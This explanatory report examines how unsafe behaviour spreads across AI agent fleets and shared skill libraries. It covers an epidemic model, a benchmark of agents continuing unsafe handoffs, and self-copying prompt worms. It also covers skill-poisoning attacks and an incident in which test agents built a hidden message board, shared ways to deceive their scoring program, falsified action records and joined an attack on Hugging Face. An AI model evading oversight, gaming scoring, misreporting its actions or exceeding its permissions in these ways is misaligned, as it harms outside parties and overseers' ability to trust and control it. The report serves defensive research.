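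The agreement would also have to specify who can overrule a wrong decision. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a security task in which an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised machine, but the agent covering for the team's lead had already isolated a different one. The analyst objected and cited its evidence. The covering agent said it had no authority to change the target, and the final record still named the wrong machine.

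## Do failures pass from one agent to the next on their own?

In that security task, the analyst agent recognised and objected to another agent's mistake. How much sharing a fleet can safely allow depends on how often agents do this. If agents rarely adopt bad behaviour from other agents' notes, messages or unfinished work, a bad lesson will usually stop spreading after a few readers, and sharing is fairly safe. If they readily adopt it and pass it on, every channel between them can spread it, including those the operator doesn't know about.

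A fault can reach many agents without being passed from one to the next. In the fleet of 1,000, 300 agents read the same integrity-check note, and 150 of them adopted it. The fault spreads from agent to agent only if some of those 150 then write notes or hand over work that leads more agents to skip the check.

### Prompts that copied themselves

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that an attacker can create such a chain on purpose. They built Morris II, a worm that targets AI email assistants. A malicious message led an assistant to copy the message's hidden instructions into the emails it sent, and those emails could then affect the recipients' assistants.

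*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two other attacks from that year. Agent Smith used a doctored image that caused agents to ignore their safety training. In a simulated population, the researchers placed the image in one agent's memory, and it spread as agents interacted in pairs. Prompt Infection used text instead of an image. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a compromised agent copied the malicious prompt and sent it to the agents connected to it.

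All three attacks relied on content designed to spread. The integrity-check note contains no instruction to copy it, so these studies don't show whether an ordinary mistake would spread the same way.

### An epidemic that starts by accident

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab argue that failures could pass from one agent to the next on their own. They distinguish between inventing an unsafe shortcut and following one. An agent might almost never decide by itself to skip an integrity check, yet skip it when the record of earlier work describes skipping it as the established plan.

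Their model borrows from the mathematics of infectious disease. It follows individual sessions, each of which is in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** the session contains nothing unsafe.
- **Exposed:** it has received unsafe material but has not acted on it or repeated it.
- **Infected:** it acts on the material and can pass it on.
- **Recovered:** it has stopped, either because the agent corrected itself or because someone isolated or reset it.

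Infection changes only the text in a session, not the base model's weights. A session that recovers has no immunity and can be infected again.

An outbreak needs a first case. If each decision has probability $p$ of producing an unsafe shortcut, and a fleet makes $M$ independent decisions, the chance of at least one first case is

$$P_{\text{seed}} = 1-(1-p)^M$$

Suppose each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a first case, and each of 1,000 agents makes 100 decisions a day. The fleet then has a 63% chance of at least one first case each day. A failure that looks negligible in tests of a single agent can therefore be routine in a large fleet.

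Whether the first case spreads depends on a different quantity, the average number of new cases that each case causes. When all agents behave alike, this is

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which an infected session passes material to others, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected sessions recover. Their ratio is the average number of sessions that one case reaches before it stops. The probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour is $q$. If $\mathcal{R}_0$ is below 1, the expected number of cases, including the first, is

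$$1+\mathcal{R}_0+\mathcal{R}_0^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\mathcal{R}_0}$$

The following figures are illustrative.

| Agents that read each affected agent's work | Share that adopt the behaviour | New cases per case | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | Keeps growing |
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 20 |

In the second row, the total would reach about 1,300 after ten rounds in an unlimited population, but a fleet of 1,000 would run out of unaffected agents first. Moving from the second row to the third requires halving the number of readers, which an operator could do by closing channels or by stopping affected agents in half the time.

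Near the threshold, a small increase in adoption can make outbreaks much larger. With two readers, raising adoption from 40% to 49% increases the expected total from 5 cases to 50. Training agents to invent fewer shortcuts makes outbreaks rarer but not smaller.

The threshold is much easier to cross when many agents use the same memory store. If each bad note gains 150 adopters, as in the fleet example, the lesson can keep spreading even if only one adopter in 150 writes a new note that gains as many. Growth slows once most of the fleet has seen the lesson, but by then the damage is widespread.

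The formula for the total assumes an unlimited population and independent contacts, but agents that share a base model may all accept or reject a lesson together. For fleets with several models, Wu and colleagues replace the single adoption rate with a matrix of rates between each pair of agent types. They haven't measured contact or recovery rates in any fleet, and they warn that testing one handoff is not enough to determine $\mathcal{R}_0$.

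### Twenty tasks with an unsafe history

The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark measures how agents respond to unsafe work already in progress. It consists of 20 administrative and technical tasks, such as handling a refund, releasing software or processing medical data. In each task, the agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one carries out a forbidden action and one completes the work safely. The inspections reveal the fact that rules out the forbidden action.

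The researchers ran each task in three versions. The agent received a legitimate request in the normal version and a harmful one in the direct version. In the third version, it received a history of work that began with the same harmful request, included the results of both inspections, and ended with a pending call to the forbidden tool. The only new instruction was to continue.

A Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote the histories. A protected log recorded what happened, and the researchers counted harm only when the agent under test itself carried out the forbidden action. The table gives the results for four model routes, each a model reached through a particular provider.

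| Model route | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The results support the distinction between inventing a shortcut and following one. The two GLM routes did no harm on normal tasks and refused or failed to complete most of the direct requests, but they carried out the forbidden action in about half the cases when it appeared as unfinished work. A fleet of agents could therefore pass the usual safety tests and still be vulnerable to a bad handoff.

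Each task was run only once in each version, so the figures are imprecise. The increase is clearest for the DeepSeek route, where nine tasks changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen, two changed one way and one the other, which could easily be chance. Zero harmful runs in 20 also doesn't show that first cases are rare, since the true rate could be as high as 13.9%.

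The same imprecision affects estimates from the epidemic model that use these results. If the 20 tasks were a random sample, an observed rate of 40% would be consistent with a true rate of about 19% to 64%. With two readers per case, each case would lead to between 0.38 and 1.28 new cases, so a fault could die out quickly or keep growing.

A follow-up test suggests that much of the influence came from the unfinished action. The researchers cut the histories short at about a quarter, half or three-quarters of their length. Harm on the DeepSeek route fell from 85% to zero at every cut. On the smaller GLM route, harm occurred in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended in reasoning or ordinary text.

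These zeros don't mean the agents recovered, because none of the 60 DeepSeek runs with a shortened history completed the task safely. The agent ran out of time in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38. An agent that stalls causes no immediate harm, but nothing shows that it has recognised the problem.

Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons why a complete history might be so persuasive. An agent may assume that someone has already approved the plan, or it may just take the next logical step. Accurate inspection results may make the bad conclusion drawn from them look more credible. A fully specified action may be more persuasive than a description of it. To test these explanations, they propose trying all eight combinations of including or omitting the observations, the reasoning and the pending action, along with a history that ends in a harmless action.

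The benchmark's figures apply most directly to systems in which one agent resumes another's unfinished session. The agent received the history as its own earlier work, not as a message from someone else, so the results could reflect a tendency to stay consistent more than trust in other agents. The integrity-check note is closer to advice, because an agent that finds it in a shared store still has to choose to skip the check. The results for shortened histories give some reason to expect a lower adoption rate in that case.

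The benchmark did not produce a chain of failures either. The researchers inserted every unsafe history themselves, and no affected agent passed anything to a third agent. The adoption rate in the model also includes agents that repeat unsafe material without acting on it, which did not count as harm in the protected log.

### Channels that operators overlook

For a failure to spread along a chain of agents, unsafe material also needs a way to travel from one agent to the next. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. In such tests, each agent usually works on its own task, often in its own container, so an operator might assume that the runs are separate.

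Separate containers did not always isolate agents from each other. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two containers joined the same network, and the researchers could pass new data from one to the other. Disabling the network stopped the transfer. The same kind of transfer failed in Harbor, another tool, which gave each project its own network.

Agents can also be connected through resources outside their containers. In one scoring system, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. Some web-browsing tests give separate runs the same accounts on the same applications, so an item saved in one run could carry information to the next, even if the runs never overlap. The researchers found this last route by reading code and settings and did not test it.

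The audit shows that these channels were available, but not that agents would use them, because no language model took part in the transfer tests and the researchers supplied the network addresses. The sample was also chosen for relevance, so it can't show how common such channels are.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all got software packages through the same internal repository, and some began leaving messages there.

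OpenAI described the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research.

The behaviour had begun in May, when agents in training left notes in the repository and others found them and added their own. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to a test in which agents were using the repository as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Heavy activity by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which it says erased all the messages, and resumed testing the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had created a new board.

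That board had 53 agents after three hours, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents shared research on how to deceive the program that scored their tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

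The attack spread through the board within hours. When one agent reported that it could get files from Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents were taking part, and the share soon exceeded 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Smaller practices spread too. One agent set up a personal inbox on the board because the main list had become too long. Another agent later looked at a third agent's inbox, called the idea a new convention in its reasoning, and created its own. Agents also shared a technique for falsifying the record of their actions, which METR found in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's method for signing messages.

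The agents showed little of the self-correction that the epidemic model allows for. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

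### Did they copy one another or reach the same idea?

Agents can behave alike because they influence one another or because they have the same training and face the same problem. The incident contains evidence of both causes, and each needs a different remedy. Closing the board would stop agents from copying one another, but each could still look for another way to communicate.

Wu and colleagues leave open how agents converged on the board, listing hidden channels, common instructions and independent discovery as possible explanations. METR's transcripts show part of how it happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They searched the repository for a way around the problem, noticed traces of other agents' activity and found the board. It remains unclear how much of what they did next they would have done without the other agents.

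Some of the evidence favours independent discovery. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about the earlier one. The idea of a personal inbox also seems to have arisen twice. Difficult tasks pushed agents towards the same behaviour. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

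OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, including the training of the research model behind most of the attack. Training then reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI says this "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents later.

Zhan and colleagues point out that halting the tests and wiping the repository did not stop the board from returning. But if the wipe erased every message, the new agents could hardly have picked up the habit from the old board. They more likely recreated it because of their training and the tasks they faced. In the epidemic model, this would mean that new first cases kept appearing, so removing the existing ones would help only temporarily.

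The attack is better evidence that agents influenced one another. It depended on access details and methods that a few agents had discovered and posted. Some agents also directed others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with one prominent coordinator. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

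Even so, the agents that joined already had a reason to. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

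The participation rate of more than 90% is a poor estimate of how readily agents in general adopt bad behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that took part in the board, so its data can't show how many noticed the board and ignored it. The agents that stayed had mostly been trying to cheat already, so they were probably much easier to recruit than agents doing routine work.

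The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal, although the test didn't measure how a model responded to other agents.

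### How much agents differ

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour as they played repeated three-player games in which they could gain by exploiting each other. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made the drift worse, while reinforcing traits the model already had reduced it. No one had planted a malicious prompt, so this is closer to accidental spread than the attacks of 2024 were. But the games rewarded exploitation, so each agent may have changed in response to the rewards rather than to the other agents.

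Agents can resist even deliberate attempts to spread harm. Most runs in Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory ended without sabotage, even when the agents had no special defence. Good behaviour doesn't spread reliably either. In its review of earlier work, *You Only Align Once* (2026) notes that cooperation can pass between agents but is often fragile and depends on the model.

Agents can't be assumed to resist failures passed on by other agents, but the evidence doesn't show that every mistake will spread widely. Several current models continued unsafe work in a large share of tests, and hundreds of agents joined a real attack. Adoption rates were highest among agents that received a nearly complete harmful action or were already seeking what the others offered. The case for restricting channels between agents is strongest where they take over unfinished work or face tasks they cannot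 complete honestly.

### An experiment that could settle it

Wu and colleagues propose running a population of agents and recording what each session reads and what it does afterwards. They would vary how the agents are connected, where the first failure occurs and which defences are in place. They would also have to distinguish failures passed between agents from those that agents reach independently.

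One way to do this would be to give three fleets of 1,000 agents the same ordinary work:

1. In the first fleet, every agent has a private memory, so any agent that adopts a shortcut must have found it alone.
2. In the second, agents share a store, but only notes from agents that discovered the shortcut themselves are visible to others. Agents can copy a discoverer, but the chain ends there.
3. In the third, every agent's notes are visible, so the lesson can pass along a chain of any length.

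Suppose that 20 agents adopt the shortcut in the first fleet, 90 in the second and 170 in the third. Of the 170, independent discovery would explain about 20, direct copying about 70 and longer chains the remaining 80. If the second and third fleets had the same number of adopters, the shortcut would have spread from popular notes without passing from agent to agent.

The researchers would need to repeat the three-fleet experiment many times and with several models. Agents that share a store influence one another, so a fleet of 1,000 agents provides one observation of an outbreak, not 1,000 independent ones. The researchers should also count recovery separately from refusals, failures and time-outs, because an agent that has stalled could still pass on what it has read.

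Full trials of this kind would be expensive. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) explores a possible shortcut, using agents' harmless interactions to predict how strongly a few committed agents will influence a group. Its tests use closed simulations of security work, so a prediction would still need checking in real fleets of agents.

The choice of lesson matters as much as the number of agents. A forbidden refund breaks a rule that an agent can look up, whereas skipping an integrity check makes more jobs finish, so each agent that tries it may see it work and have a reason to recommend it. An experiment that used only openly harmful actions could therefore underestimate how far a mistake that looks useful would spread.

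## Do quality checks keep bad lessons out of shared libraries?

A shortcut that looks useful to the agents that try it can also pass a quality check. Supporters of pooling rely on validation, which admits a lesson to the shared library only after it has worked on real tasks. Critics reply that validation usually measures whether a lesson gets work done, which doesn't show that it is safe or that its source is trustworthy. The disagreement matters most in open libraries, where most contributors don't know one another.

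### How EvoMap decides what to publish

EvoMap is an open network on which agents publish fixes for other agents to reuse. *Behind EvoMap*, from May 2026, is a study of about 1.5 million entries and 128,000 agents, with data collected over 47 days in February and March. The network has three kinds of entry:

- A Gene is a general guide to one type of problem. It states when to use it, what the agent must not do and which tests a solution has to pass.
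- A Capsule is a specific fix made under a Gene's guidance. For a data job that an integrity check has blocked, it might be a script that refreshes the recorded fingerprints.
- An EvolutionEvent records a change to a Capsule, including its size and the Genes that guided it.

An agent with a problem searches its own store, then EvoMap's central Hub. If neither has a suitable fix, it writes one, and it can upload the result. The Hub hides new uploads until it promotes them, which depends on a score from 0 to 100. With each part scaled to the same range, the published formula is

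$$\text{score} = 0.35\,I + 0.30\,U + 0.20\,S + 0.15\,F$$

$I$ is an "intrinsic" rating of the entry, $U$ measures use by other agents, $S$ reflects votes and reviews, and $F$ is freshness, which falls when nobody uses the entry. An entry needs at least 25 points. EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* lists five more conditions, including that the entry's intrinsic rating is at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that no more than half of its validations have failed.

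The publishing agent supplies five of the six values that determine the intrinsic rating: its confidence, its run of successes, the size of the change, the number of conditions that trigger the fix and the length of the summary. The sixth is the agent's reputation, which starts at 50, above the 30 required for promotion.

To see how much the reported values matter, the researchers used new accounts to publish about 30 test entries for each set of values. The entries contained text from academic abstracts and no working fix.

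| Reported values | Intrinsic rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0.182 | 23.9 |
| Typical | 0.602 | 38.6 |
| Best possible | 0.649 | 40.2 |

These results fit a simple line, $17.5 + 35I$, with $I$ on the scale from 0 to 1. A new entry therefore starts with about 17.5 points before any agent has used it, mostly for being fresh. At the minimum intrinsic rating of 0.4, it would have 31.5 points, so the threshold of 25 adds little protection against new entries. (EvoMap uses a cautious lower estimate of the score for promotion, so the real margin may be smaller.)

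Exaggerating from typical to the best possible values added only 1.6 points. The larger problem is that an entry with no fix in it could outscore about 65% of promoted Capsules by reporting typical values. The shortcut of skipping the integrity check could score well even if the agent reported everything truthfully, because it needs only a small change and produces an unbroken run of finished jobs.

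### Tests that cannot fail

EvoMap also expects each Gene to come with tests, but the researchers found none in 66.0% of Genes. Another 18.2% had only trivial tests, such as a command that prints a success message, so over 84% had no meaningful test. The researchers identified some of the trivial tests by running them on a machine without the fix. A test that passes there cannot be testing the fix. The Hub could screen new Genes the same way.

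As an extra safeguard, connected agents validate proposed fixes by default by rerunning the proposer's own test commands, according to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the guide to the network's agent software. This can expose a fix that works only on its author's machine, but an empty test will pass on every machine. The software also keeps outside entries in a separate area until the operator confirms having verified them, so this protection depends on the operator actually checking.

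EvoMap argues that selection has several layers, so votes and usage can correct a poor initial score. In the data, however, 99% of entries had no votes and 99% had a usage score below 0.1, so the later layers had almost no information to use for corrections. The record of changes was also sparse, with 95 EvolutionEvents for 792,481 Capsules.

The rewards help explain the number of untested entries. A promotion earns 20 credits whether or not anyone uses the entry, and the Hub had promoted 75% of them. EvoMap withholds these credits from near-duplicates, though.

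### Most entries reach nobody, but a few travel far

No agent had ever called, or downloaded, 98% of the entries. EvoMap's *Homepage Data Explained* gives 6% as an example value for references between agents over a week, which is a different measure but also suggests modest reuse. A bad lesson chosen at random would probably harm nobody beyond its author, and in this sense low demand protects the network better than its quality checks do.

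The protection disappears for popular entries. Called entries in groups on a common topic averaged 648 calls each, and called entries outside such groups averaged 247. Suppose 1,000 faulty entries were scattered at random through the library. About 980 would reach nobody, while the other 20 would receive between

$$20 \times 247 \approx 4{,}900 \quad \text{and} \quad 20 \times 648 \approx 13{,}000$$

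calls. The real total could be far from this range because calls are so unevenly distributed. Among promoted Capsules, three calls were enough to reach about the 99th percentile, so a small minority must account for most of the traffic.

The popular entries also tend to be early ones. Within topic groups, 92.8% of called entries were older than 90% of the rest of their group. Older entries had more time to be called, but the researchers also found that reuse concentrates on whichever entry agents choose first. If that entry is faulty, agents may keep using it even after a better one is published.

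The study measured how often entries were reused, but not how much harm they caused or how many of the popular ones were wrong. Several calls can also come from the same agent. The study does show that an operator with limited time should check the most-used entries first, because a fault in one of them could affect hundreds of tasks.

### Three sessions out of 30

EvoMap lets an agent publish its fix directly. Alibaba's SkillClaw seems safer because users contribute only sessions, and its evolver model selects the lessons to take from them. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement with an attack called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker is an ordinary user who can read the published skills and contribute sessions, but cannot see other users' sessions, change the evolver or edit the library.

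The attack succeeds only if it gets past three obstacles:

- **Inclusion:** the attacker's sessions pass any filter and reach the evolver.
- **Attribution:** the evolver treats the planted behaviour as a reusable lesson, not as an accident or unsafe advice.
- **Realisation:** the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

The attacker's main obstacle is attribution, because SkillClaw's evolver is supposed to ignore weak or isolated evidence. The researchers planted four kinds of behaviour in a spreadsheet skill, with the attacker supplying 3 of the 30 sessions in each trial. They repeated the test on Trace2Skill, which analyses successful and failed runs separately before combining the lessons.

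| Planted behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out sensitive data | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Changing where software comes from | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switching off safety checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| Total | 546 of 600 (91.0%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

The behaviour closest to the integrity-check shortcut was the easiest to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each system looks for. Trace2Skill received the attacker's sessions as failures and looked for a missing step that would have repaired them, and switching off a check doesn't look like one. SkillClaw received successes, in which the same change could look like part of a good workflow. Whether a system is given sessions as failures or successes may therefore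 matter as much as any later filter.

The success rate of the attack on SkillClaw also depended on which model was the evolver. The attack succeeded in 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4 and in all 100 with each of two other models.

Repetition mattered more than the attacker's share of the pool. In a smaller test on SkillClaw, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one planted session among 30, in 21 with two, and in all 25 with three. With three planted sessions in a pool of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. The case for pooling depends on treating repeated evidence as a sign that a lesson is general, but a few coordinated accounts can produce the same repetition.

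### What the 91% leaves out

SkillClaw has an optional judge that rates sessions and an optional verifier that tests a skill before publication. Chen and colleagues switched both off, so their 91% failure rate shows that the evolver is a weak defence by itself but doesn't measure how often the whole system fails.

The researchers counted a success when the planted behaviour appeared in the new skill's wording, so the figures don't measure harm. No agent carried out the behaviour, and the planted text used inert addresses, paths and settings. An agent might never use a skill with a planted instruction, or a limit on its permissions might block the action.

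The verifier could make a large difference. In the Alibaba trial, it accepted 6 of 19 proposals. If it accepted poisoned proposals at the same rate, the chance of publishing one in a given night would be

$$0.91 \times \frac{6}{19} \approx 29\%$$

If each night's result were independent, an attacker who tried on five nights would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual acceptance rate for poisoned skills could be much lower or higher than the rate assumed here. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge and verifier check a skill's quality but not whether its source is trustworthy, so a skill that does its job and also leaks data might pass both.

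They offer a little evidence for that concern. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, the agent fully solved 20% with a poisoned skill and 18% with no skill, so the poison evidently didn't make the skill useless. But SkillClaw's verifier compares a new skill with the old one, and the test didn't include that comparison, so we don't know whether the poisoned version would have scored better than the old one.

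### Counting independent supporters

Repeated evidence for a lesson may all come from one attacker, so a library could check who supplied it. Chen and colleagues tried this in a pilot. Their provenance-diversity gate requires support from at least three users and three separate groups of contributors. It rejects a lesson if one source supplies most of the evidence, and it penalises sessions with very similar wording.

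The gate blocked all 25 poisoned candidates that came from a single group, and it accepted one harmless lesson supported by five varied sessions. With no failures in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 11%. One harmless example is too few to estimate how many good lessons the gate would reject. In the pilot, the researchers also assumed that the system already had a record of which sessions supported which lesson, and they acknowledge that coordinated fake accounts could imitate variety.

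Even a gate that counted independent supporters perfectly would not stop an honest mistake. If several users with out-of-date fingerprints truthfully report that skipping the check finishes the job, the support is real and the gate accepts the shortcut.

The count can also become circular. Once a bad skill enters the library, agents that follow it produce sessions with the same behaviour for many different users. The next night, the evolver may count those sessions as independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it, because they ran only one round of learning. Recording which skill version each session used would let the system exclude evidence that the skill itself had produced.

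### When every session is correct

A bad lesson can enter a shared library even when nothing went wrong in the sessions it came from. For example, an agent might take a shortcut that is safe only on disposable test files. If the saved skill includes the shortcut but not that condition, other agents will use it on customers' files too.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) turned this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker selects 15 successful sessions in which the target behaviour was right for the task and attaches notes about why they succeeded, but cannot alter what the agents did or whether their answers were correct. The researchers then measured how agents performed on later tasks with the resulting skills from Trace2Skill and another skill-learning system, AutoSkill.

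| Later task | System | Accuracy after ordinary learning | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | AutoSkill | 94.00% | 24.00% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Trace2Skill | 92.00% | 13.00% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | AutoSkill | 80.00% | 57.62% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Trace2Skill | 78.57% | 3.81% |
| Writing data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 53.57% | 44.05% |
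| Writing data-analysis code | Trace2Skill | 53.57% | 35.95% |

Three of the figures for the sentence tasks are far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the skills were pushing agents towards wrong answers. The paper's headline attack success rate of 95.71% is the highest across six settings, and the lowest is 17.86%.

These results are stronger evidence than a count of phrases in a skill, because they show damage in later work. Many systems depend on checking that every source session succeeded, and that check would have found no problem here. But the damage was wrong answers on benchmarks, not dangerous actions.

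The attacker's notes caused much of the damage in some tests. With AutoSkill, removing them brought accuracy on the first task back up from 24% to 96%, so the correct sessions alone didn't produce the bad rule. On the coding task, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44.05% to 45.24%, still well below the accuracy achieved with ordinary learning. Refusing explanations written by contributors may be an easy defence for some kinds of work but nearly useless for others.

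Zhang and colleagues also tested the PoisonedEvolution attack and got contradictory results. In a pilot, all 18 attempts to plant a complete behaviour failed, including all nine on Trace2Skill, which that system's own analysis rejected. In the main comparison, however, the attack on Trace2Skill cut accuracy on the second sentence task from 78.57% to 5.71%. A system's built-in analysis can evidently stop some bad lessons, but results for one task or planted behaviour don't reliably predict results for another.

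### Safety loss from ordinary work

Agents can also become less safe with no attacker involved. Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent draw lessons from ordinary software problems for three rounds, without changing its base model (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025). The share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't lead to the harm requested.

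In one of their examples, a customer-service agent learns a lesson that is useful by the only measure it has, customer ratings. It sees that refunds lead to good ratings, so it starts offering them to customers who haven't asked for one. The customers are happy and the ratings rise, but the business never agreed to these refunds.

Shao and colleagues tested this tendency in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time chose what had earned good feedback before over what the user or the business needed. The researchers wrote the records of past feedback by hand, so the test shows how agents respond to a misleading record, not how often ordinary work produces one.

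Newer experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to one model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, published in April 2026, covers seven models and three safety benchmarks. After agents learned only from harmless tasks, the rate at which they carried out harmful requests rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points across all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

The researchers also checked whether longer prompts could explain the change. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before learning and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the learned experience with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so the increase came from the content of the experience.

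Part of the increase in unsafe cases reflects greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe on a household benchmark, depending on the model, the main reason was that the experience taught the agent to format its output correctly. Before that, a technical error had kept the agent from completing the harmful task. A test of usefulness would count the better formatting as an improvement.

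Storing examples of refusals limited the damage, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests. An operator who adds these examples until the safety score recovers may therefore lose some of the benefit of learning.

These experiments used each agent's own memory, so they don't show that sharing makes the effect worse. Sharing might, because GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more entries at once. Checking entries individually would not help, since each one described a harmless task that had gone well. The problem can only be detected by testing the agent again after it learns. Lonkar's rule, which blocks any update that weakens a protected capability too much, could do this if the operator counted refusing harmful requests as a protected capability.

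### Useful is not the same as allowed

Validation often treats whether an action gets good results and whether an agent is allowed to take it as the same question. In the refund example, more data can show whether refunds improve ratings, but the business still has to decide whether an agent may give them, even if they satisfy many customers.

Storing a lesson and sharing it need separate permissions. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PoisonedEvolution) distinguish permission to store something from its authority to influence a later action. A company may want to keep a record that an agent skipped an integrity check, if only to investigate it, without letting other agents treat that record as an instruction. A library whose only status is "accepted" has no way to mark the difference.

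The integrity-check shortcut shows what each kind of check can and cannot establish.

| Check | What a pass shows | Would it stop the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMap's score | The publisher reported good results and a small change | Probably not |
| Comparison on the day's tasks | The new skill scores better | No, if the score counts finished jobs |
| Count of independent supporters | Several contributors had the same experience | No, if their fingerprints are all out of date |
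| Repeat test on harmful requests | The agent still refuses them | No, because an ordinary data job is not a harmful request |
| Rule that the check is compulsory | The lesson leaves the required check in place | Yes |

Only the check in the last row reliably stops the shortcut, and only if someone has written the rule. People cannot approve every lesson in a library with a million entries, but most lessons don't need approval. An operator could, for example, let agents freely share the correct format for a web request but require approval for any lesson that removes a required step or gives an agent new powers.

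Permission also matters because a system that repeatedly chooses whatever finishes the most work can accumulate departures from the rules, even when each one looks minor. The survey presents this as a possible cause of drift and does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. Many useful lessons, such as refreshing an out-of-date fingerprint, make a system both faster and safer.

### A test with every check switched on

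A decisive experiment would run a complete shared library with the session judge, the publication test and the provenance gate all active. It would measure what agents do with the skills the library publishes. Agents that had contributed nothing to the library would use it for ordinary work in a closed test environment, where their tools would record every action.

The researchers would build libraries from three kinds of sessions: ordinary ones, ordinary ones mixed with an attacker's, and correct ones from situations where a shortcut happens to be safe. They would run each kind with the checks on and with them off. Another group of agents would use the original, unrevised library to show how much harm occurs without shared learning.

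They would have to count several outcomes:

- harmful actions during ordinary work, including skipped safeguards;
- harmful requests that agents carry out;
- harmless requests that agents refuse;
- good lessons that the checks keep out;
- ordinary tasks that agents complete correctly.

Without the last three, a check that rejects everything would look perfectly safe. The experiment would also need tasks just outside the conditions in which a lesson is valid, because otherwise an overgeneralised skill could pass unnoticed. If an agent learned a shortcut on disposable files, for example, the experiment could include a task that involves customers' files.

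*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied part of this approach to individual agents. It found that agents later retrieved harmful skills stored in their own skill banks and acted on them. A shared library raises the further question of whether the harm reaches agents that never interacted with the attacker.

As with fleets that share a store, all the agents that use one library count as a single observation, so the sample size is the number of libraries. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of libraries cause harm, the researchers would need to test about 300 libraries and find no failures.

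Supporters of pooling would have a strong case if the checks removed nearly all the extra harm and kept most of the gain in completed work. If the checks stopped the attacker's lessons but agents still became less safe after ordinary work, operators would need to retest the agents, not just screen contributors better. If bad lessons passed the checks about as often as good ones, the critics would be right that the checks measure only usefulness.

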